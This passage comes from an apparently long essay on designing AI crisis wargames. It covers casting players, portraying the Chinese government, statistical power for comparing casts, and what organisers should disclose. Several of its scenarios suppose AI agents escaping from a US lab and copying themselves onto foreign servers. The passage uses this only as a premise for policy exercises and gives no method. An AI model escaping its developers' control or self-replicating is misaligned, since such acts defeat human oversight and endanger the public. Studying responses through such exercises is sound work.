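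The Chinese team had little to offer the United States, which had more computing power and was prepared to accept the risk. It couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal. This result concerns what a capable, worried Chinese government could achieve, not whether the real one is capable or worried. It can still be useful, because if even this China can't get a pause, American planners shouldn't count on Beijing's caution to protect them.

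But one game is weak support for that conclusion. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and one participant thought China could have pushed harder for a deal. The AI's goals also came from a random draw that included friendly and hostile ones, so luck may explain part of the difference from the earlier game.

Relying on a single guess about China can lead to the wrong advice, even if that guess is the most likely one. Suppose organisers want to compare two American offers after a dangerous AI incident. One demands a joint halt to large training runs within 72 hours, and the other begins with a technical meeting. The organisers write one brief for an alarmed Chinese government and another for a government that suspects a trick, then play each offer with each brief ten times.

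| American offer | Alarmed China halts | Suspicious China halts | Average if there is a 60% chance that China is alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint halt within 72 hours | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5.8 of 10 |
| Technical meeting first | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6.2 of 10 |

Organisers who played only the more likely version of China, the alarmed one, would recommend the 72-hour offer, which worked nine times out of ten. Once they include the suspicious version, the technical meeting does slightly better. If p is the probability that China is alarmed, the 72-hour offer succeeds with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) and the technical meeting with probability 0.7p + 0.5(1 − p). The 72-hour offer is the better choice when p is above two-thirds, so Washington can choose without knowing exactly what Beijing thinks. The games can't supply p, which Washington has to estimate from intelligence and other outside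 evidence.

Military researchers have varied China in a similar way. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) describes 15 runs of a wargame set in 2028 that varied China's nuclear posture and the authority of American forces to strike the Chinese mainland. An AI crisis game could vary how much the leader trusts American evidence or how quickly bad news reaches the top. Two or three versions are probably enough for most organisers, because each one needs several runs. The versions should differ in ways that could change the decision, and they should not all make the mistake of assuming that the government obeys its leader instantly.

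An organiser can easily have a language model play many versions of the Chinese government by giving it a different persona each time. But the model may just repeat the descriptions of China in its training texts, and personas sometimes change its wording more than its decisions. Lamparth and colleagues also mention that early American efforts to replace human players with computer models produced more "rational" play but more nuclear use.

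### When the specialists disagree

All these remedies may only replace one group's guess with another's. Specialists disagree about basic questions, émigrés may be out of touch, and participants in unofficial dialogues don't run China. No choice of players removes this problem, but organisers can make it much easier for other people to find the mistakes.

Critics need a record of what the players assumed. Bloomfield wanted each team to write down, before play began, its goals, its view of the situation and how it expected events to unfold. RAND's referees could require players to explain any move in writing and state the consequences they expected. Suppose a Chinese team rejects a pause because it believes American labs will keep training in secret. If the team has written that reason down, a critic can argue that Beijing would or wouldn't believe this, without having to accept or reject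 the whole portrayal.

Specialists who didn't play can then review the moves, usually better after the game than during it, when they could block moves. When the MIT students anticipated the revolt in Algeria, the umpires questioned whether it was plausible. If they had struck out the move, the game would have lost one of its best predictions. A reviewer who objects afterwards can be just as wrong, but the move and the objection both stay on record.

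The reviewers should work separately. They should also not know how the game ended, because a disastrous ending can make an earlier decision look foolish. For each Chinese move, reviewers could say who in Beijing would have resisted it and what move they themselves would have expected instead. The organisers could also mix in a few real but little-known Chinese decisions, with names and dates removed. If the reviewers call half of the real decisions implausible, their opinion of the moves in the game shouldn't count for much.

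Suppose six specialists review a Chinese team's decision to delay two training runs. If five find it plausible, the organisers have some reason to keep that portrayal. If they split evenly, the organisers could write a second version of the Chinese team based on the objections and run the game again. Six people who rely on the same translated documents could all make the same mistake, so at least one should have other sources. A Chinese expert who would refuse to play Xi in front of Americans might be willing to read the moves and explain in private which ones look strange.

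## How should a cast be matched to the purpose of a game?

How much care each role deserves depends on the question the game is meant to answer. If the organisers only want to know whether an American agency can reach a cloud company at three in the morning, recruiting six specialists to check a Chinese team's moves would be a waste. Avin and colleagues start planning a game by identifying its objective. War on the Rocks advises sponsors to state clearly what a wargame must achieve while leaving the designers room to apply their experience.

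### From a question to a guest list

Organisers can get from a question to a cast in five steps:

1. State the question in a form that players' decisions could answer. "How would Washington handle a rogue AI?" is too vague. "Would Washington warn Beijing within a day, and if not, what would delay it?" is specific enough.
2. List the decisions that could change the answer. Here, the lab decides when to report the escape, the intelligence agencies decide which evidence to release, and the president's advisers decide whether a warning is worth the embarrassment.
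3. Give each of those decisions a seat. If two people in the same organisation could obstruct each other, they need separate seats.
4. Write down what the player in each seat has to know, and choose the player pool most likely to know it.
5. Script everyone else before play begins.

Choosing the pool of players is probably the hardest step, because a famous player may not have the right knowledge. The player who decides what evidence goes to Beijing should have experience approving the release of secret material to a foreign government. A middle-ranking intelligence officer may have done that many times, while a former secretary of state may never have done it. If the organisers only want to know how players respond to a changed condition, the experiments on students and officials suggest that a cheaper pool may be enough, as long as a few officials also play as a check.

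Sometimes none of the available players has the knowledge a role requires. In their early games, Avin and colleagues tried meeting each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to flesh out the role, and asking players to do background reading. A short meeting can explain what a cloud company's contracts allow, but it can't replace years of following Chinese politics. If the question the game explores depends entirely on the missing knowledge, changing the question is better than casting someone who will have to guess.

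Organisers should choose players to suit the game's question, rather than start from whoever has already accepted an invitation. Twelve economists would suit a game about AI agents disrupting the banks, but not one about whether a general would obey an AI company's chief executive. If the guest list is already fixed, the organiser should pick a question that those guests can help to answer.

### Four kinds of policy game

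Elizabeth Bartels's 2020 dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*, distinguishes four kinds of policy game: system exploration, alternative conditions, innovation and evaluation. This scheme, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, leaves out teaching and divides exploration into understanding a problem and inventing solutions to it. Each kind of game needs a different cast, even if the crisis is always the escape of AI agents from an American lab.

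In a system exploration game, organisers want to learn how the parts of a problem fit together. They need players who each know a different part, such as an engineer who has shut down a data centre, a lawyer who knows the emergency powers and someone who has negotiated with the Chinese government. A second lawyer with the same experience would add little, and the players' rank hardly matters.

A game that compares alternative conditions, such as groups with and without a back channel to Beijing, is a hypothesis test. The organisers should randomly choose which groups get the channel. They also need enough similar players to fill many runs, so a hundred mid-level analysts may be more useful than ten former ministers.

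In a game meant for innovation, the players have to come up with options nobody has written down yet. Whoever wrote the current plan may be a poor choice, since they have already rejected some alternatives. Engineers, students and people from other industries may do better, with one expert in the room to point out which ideas are impossible.

In an evaluation game, organisers test how well a particular option would work, such as a draft plan for disconnecting infected servers. They need the people who would carry out the plan and people with a reason to resist it, including a red team if an adversary could exploit it. The plan's author can answer questions but shouldn't judge whether the plan succeeded. A rehearsal needs much the same cast, except that its players should be the people who need the practice.

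### One escaped AI, two casts

RAND's format allows up to 16 players. The table shows two hypothetical ways to fill 16 seats for the same loss-of-control scenario, in which AI agents have escaped from an American lab and copied themselves onto servers in several countries, including China. One cast is for the US government to rehearse its response, and the other is for researchers to explore bargaining between Washington and Beijing.

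| Actor | Rehearsing the US response | Exploring US–China bargaining | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 2: national security adviser and press secretary (serving staff) | 1: president (former senior official) | The rehearsal needs the people who would run the response, while bargaining needs someone who can accept a deal |
| US departments | 7: State, Pentagon, Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice, intelligence (serving deputies) | 4: State, Pentagon, Commerce, intelligence (former officials) | Treasury, Homeland Security and Justice matter more to a shutdown at home than to terms with Beijing |
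| US technical agencies | 3: cyber defence, FBI, government AI testing (people who do these jobs) | None: the script reports what they find | Their speed and authority are part of the rehearsal |
| American lab | 2: head of incident response and a lawyer (lab employees) | 2: chief executive and head of security (former lab employees) | The rehearsal tests how the lab hands over its logs, while in bargaining it can resist what Washington offers |
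| Owners of infected systems | 2: a cloud company and a water company (their own staff) | None: they obey after a scripted delay | Only the rehearsal is about how to reach them |
| Chinese government | None: some groups get a helpful scripted reply, others a hostile one | 6: leader, foreign ministry, military, state security, internet regulator, industry ministry (China specialists and, if possible, Chinese experts) | A script would decide the bargaining in advance |
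| Chinese AI company | None | 2: chief executive and chief engineer (people who have worked in Chinese technology companies) | It may want to finish a training run that Beijing has offered to stop |
| Third country with infected servers | None: it appears in the news | 1: foreign minister (diplomat from such a country) | It could host inspectors or refuse them |
| **Total** | **16** | **16** | |

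Cloud providers could be scripted when the question was whether governments and a lab would work together. In the rehearsal they are a player role, because the organisers want to find out how long a disconnection takes and who has to approve it.

Serving officials suit the rehearsal, despite their caution and busy schedules, because they need the practice. Former officials suit the bargaining game better because they can offer to relax chip controls without anyone mistaking the offer for policy.

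The sixteen players in the bargaining cast should sit in five teams: the US government, the US lab, the Chinese government, the Chinese company and the third country. Five teams make ten negotiating pairs, whereas sixteen players negotiating separately would make 120. The Chinese government gets six players, one more than the US government, because Western players easily treat it as a single actor. Those six also need conflicting goals.

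The two games would support different conclusions. If the Justice Department's player can't name a law that allows the government to disconnect a private data centre, the rehearsal has revealed a problem that lawyers can check the next morning. A smooth rehearsal is weaker evidence that the plan works, because the right people were already present and expecting a crisis. Beijing's scripted replies can show only whether the plan copes with a refusal.

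In the bargaining game, the Chinese industry ministry might demand relief from chip controls, and the American team might find that it can't promise this within three days. American officials could then prepare for that demand, though the real Chinese government might not make it. The script also assumes that American agencies can carry out the resulting deal. To test that, the organisers could give the terms of the deal to the officials in the next rehearsal. *Adding Shots on Target* (Bartels, 2017) likewise describes series of games that look at one problem from different perspectives.

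### Who played Intelligence Rising

Real organisers can rarely choose their players this freely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report running 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. Five games, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to take a strong interest in AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38 for their own members, usually with 8 to 12 players.

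Half of those 38 were university courses, other training courses or student groups. Think tanks and other non-profits arranged seven, AI companies four, academic groups three, insurers two and other groups three. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth, so the players came mostly from circles already interested in AI strategy. Twenty-one games took place in the UK, seven in the United States, six in continental Europe, one in Singapore and eight online. Players tended to be young, well educated, affluent and from Europe and North America.

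At least 39 of the 43 games included some players with expert knowledge of AI, but the number of these players and their experience varied widely. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were still training for such work. In a further 14, at least a couple of players were in one of these two groups.

This cast is reasonable for teaching, the game's main purpose, but narrow for learning how companies and governments behave. A game designer interviewed by War Room argued for involving people whose experience differs from that of the usual policy circles, and admitted that finding them takes work. An organiser who relies on word of mouth avoids that work and will tend to get players who resemble the earlier ones.

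### Could the cast explain why nobody waited?

In Intelligence Rising, no team that was about to deploy the game's most advanced AI delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost all the games.

The result is unlikely to be luck. If teams like these delayed in 10 percent of games, the chance of seeing no delay in 43 games would be about 1 percent (0.9^43). But that calculation only covers these kinds of players under these rules. The cast could still have produced the result, and could have made delay either more or less likely.

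If the players acted on their own opinions, this cast should have delayed more often than most, because many of its members knew and worried about AI risk. Less worried players would then delay even less, which makes the finding more alarming. But people who worry about AI risk often believe that companies will race to the end. A player with that belief may launch an unsafe system because that seems the most realistic way to play a company. Real executives, who have lawyers and reputations to think about, might then delay more often than these players did.

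The six games with AI companies and insurers offer a small check, since their players were perhaps less likely to see a company as reckless. None of those games ended in a delay either. This doesn't settle much, because if such groups delayed in 30 percent of games, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of seeing no delays in six games.

The rules may explain more than the cast. More than one team often reaches the most advanced AI on the final turn, so a company that waits may see its rival deploy and have no later turn in which to benefit from waiting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that players in some games paused AI development before reaching that level, often with good results. Players like these can evidently imagine stopping, but they may find it much harder once the system is ready, a rival is close behind and the game is nearly over.

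To separate these explanations, the organisers could recruit some company teams from the usual circles and others from managers who have postponed a real product. They would tell half the groups of each kind which turn was the last. If only the managers delayed, the cast would be the more likely explanation. If both kinds of player delayed when they didn't know the ending, the rules would be the more likely explanation. If nobody delayed in any version, there would be more reason to blame the race itself.

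### When opinions decide the advice

The link between players' views and their advice is easier to see in RAND's six runs of Two Moonshots. Predd and colleagues found that players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's AI progress or speeding up America's. Players who emphasised safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain an advantage over the other wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

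The published findings describe views that players expressed during the game. Some players may have arrived with these views, and others may have been persuaded by another player. A short questionnaire before play would show which players already held them. Either way, the views mattered so much that the choice of players could decide the result.

Suppose each group has 13 players, nobody changes their mind and the majority decides. If 40 percent of the player pool puts safety first, about 23 percent of groups will have a majority for an understanding with Beijing. That share rises to about 94 percent if 70 percent of the pool puts safety first. An organiser could therefore reverse the usual outcome, without changing the scenario, by recruiting at an AI safety conference instead of a defence institute.

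Two Moonshots is still good evidence of which beliefs divide people who advise on AI. It shows, for example, that much of the advice depends on how long a lead in AGI would last, so officials should find that out. But the number of players or groups that favoured cooperation would be weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do, unless the organisers had reason to think the cabinet held similar views.

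### How many runs does a comparison need?

Players in one room influence each other, so organisers have to count runs, not people, when they compare casts. If all 16 players in a run vote for a deal, that counts as one result.

Private answers to a questionnaire contain somewhat more information, but 16 answers from one room still contain less than 16 from separate rooms. If r is the correlation between the answers of people in the same room, 16 players provide about as much information as 16 / (1 + 15r) independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, that is about three people.

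Suppose the organisers play the bargaining game with two different casts. They expect 30 percent of the first cast's runs to end in cooperation, and want to be able to detect it if the figure for the second cast is 60 percent. Let p₁ and p₂ be these two shares and p̄ their average, 0.45. The number of runs needed for each cast is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

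The 1.96 keeps the risk of mistaking luck for a real difference at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the organisers an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real. With the numbers filled in:

n = [1.96 × 0.704 + 0.84 × 0.671]² / 0.3² ≈ 42

The organisers therefore need about 42 runs with each cast, or 84 in total. Published AI crisis games have had far fewer runs. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical equal split of the existing runs between two casts.

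| Exercise | Runs played | Could two casts sharing these runs reveal a rise from 30 to 60 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's rogue-AI scenario | 4 | No: with two runs each, no result could be statistically significant |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | No, for the same reason |
| RAND's AI-generated virus scenario | 10 | Less than a one in ten chance |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | About an even chance |

The number of players can be a misleading measure of sample size. Shenk and colleagues had 119 players in the virus scenario, which would be a respectable sample if each had decided alone, but they played in only ten groups.

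None of these exercises set out to compare casts, so the small numbers aren't a failure. Rich Girven, who works on RAND's games, describes their goal as preparedness, not prediction. In late 2025, Girven counted 52 runs in about a year across nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six per scenario. RAND now reports hundreds of simulations, so it could probably manage 84 runs of a single scenario. With 16 players and two hours per run, that would take 2,688 hours of players' time, compared with the about 1,400 that Girven counted for all 52 runs. If nobody played twice, it would also take 1,344 people, far more than anyone could recruit from among former cabinet members.

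Organisers can reduce the number of runs by looking for larger differences. The same formula gives five runs per cast for detecting a rise from 10 to 90 percent, although it is unreliable for such small samples. Organisers can also limit players' options, since *Wargames as Data* (2023) points out that a wargame with more options needs a larger sample. It also warns that players may become careless if a game is too simple to engage them. A reasonable compromise for the bargaining game would be to let the teams negotiate freely, then make each government accept or reject a written offer at the end.

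If even that is too expensive, a few runs with each cast can still show which objections, misunderstandings and demands come up. The organisers should then publish those and leave out percentages.

### What should the organisers disclose?

Readers can judge a result only if they know who produced it. Smith and colleagues set a good example by reporting how many players of each kind took part in every run. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the date, facilitator, type of group and location of every game, and whether the group paid. Such lists would be much more useful if the organisers also linked each finding to the runs it came from.

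A published account should list every role, including those that the facilitator or the script supplied, and give the player pool for each. Totals alone don't show who played which role. "Eight former officials and eight students" could describe a game in which the officials played the United States and the students played China. The account can describe officials who need anonymity as "a former deputy secretary" or "a serving civil servant".

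The organisers should also say where they sent invitations, roughly how many people declined, and whether the players already had strong views on AI risk or China. For Two Moonshots, those views could matter more than the players' job titles.

It is easy to overlook whether players already know each other. Players at the five conference games of Intelligence Rising didn't, while the other 38 games brought together members of existing groups. A junior employee who plays the president may hesitate to overrule a defence secretary played by their own manager. Old friends may also trust each other's promises more than rival governments would, which could make cooperation look too easy.

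Readers need the most detail about the people who played foreign governments, including their nationality, the languages they read, and whether they had lived in the country or dealt with its officials. For the invented bargaining game, the account might state that three American academics, two retired diplomats and a Chinese economist played the Chinese government, and that four of them had worked together before but none had served in that government. Instead of "Beijing rejected the offer," the account should then name the players who rejected it and give their reasons.
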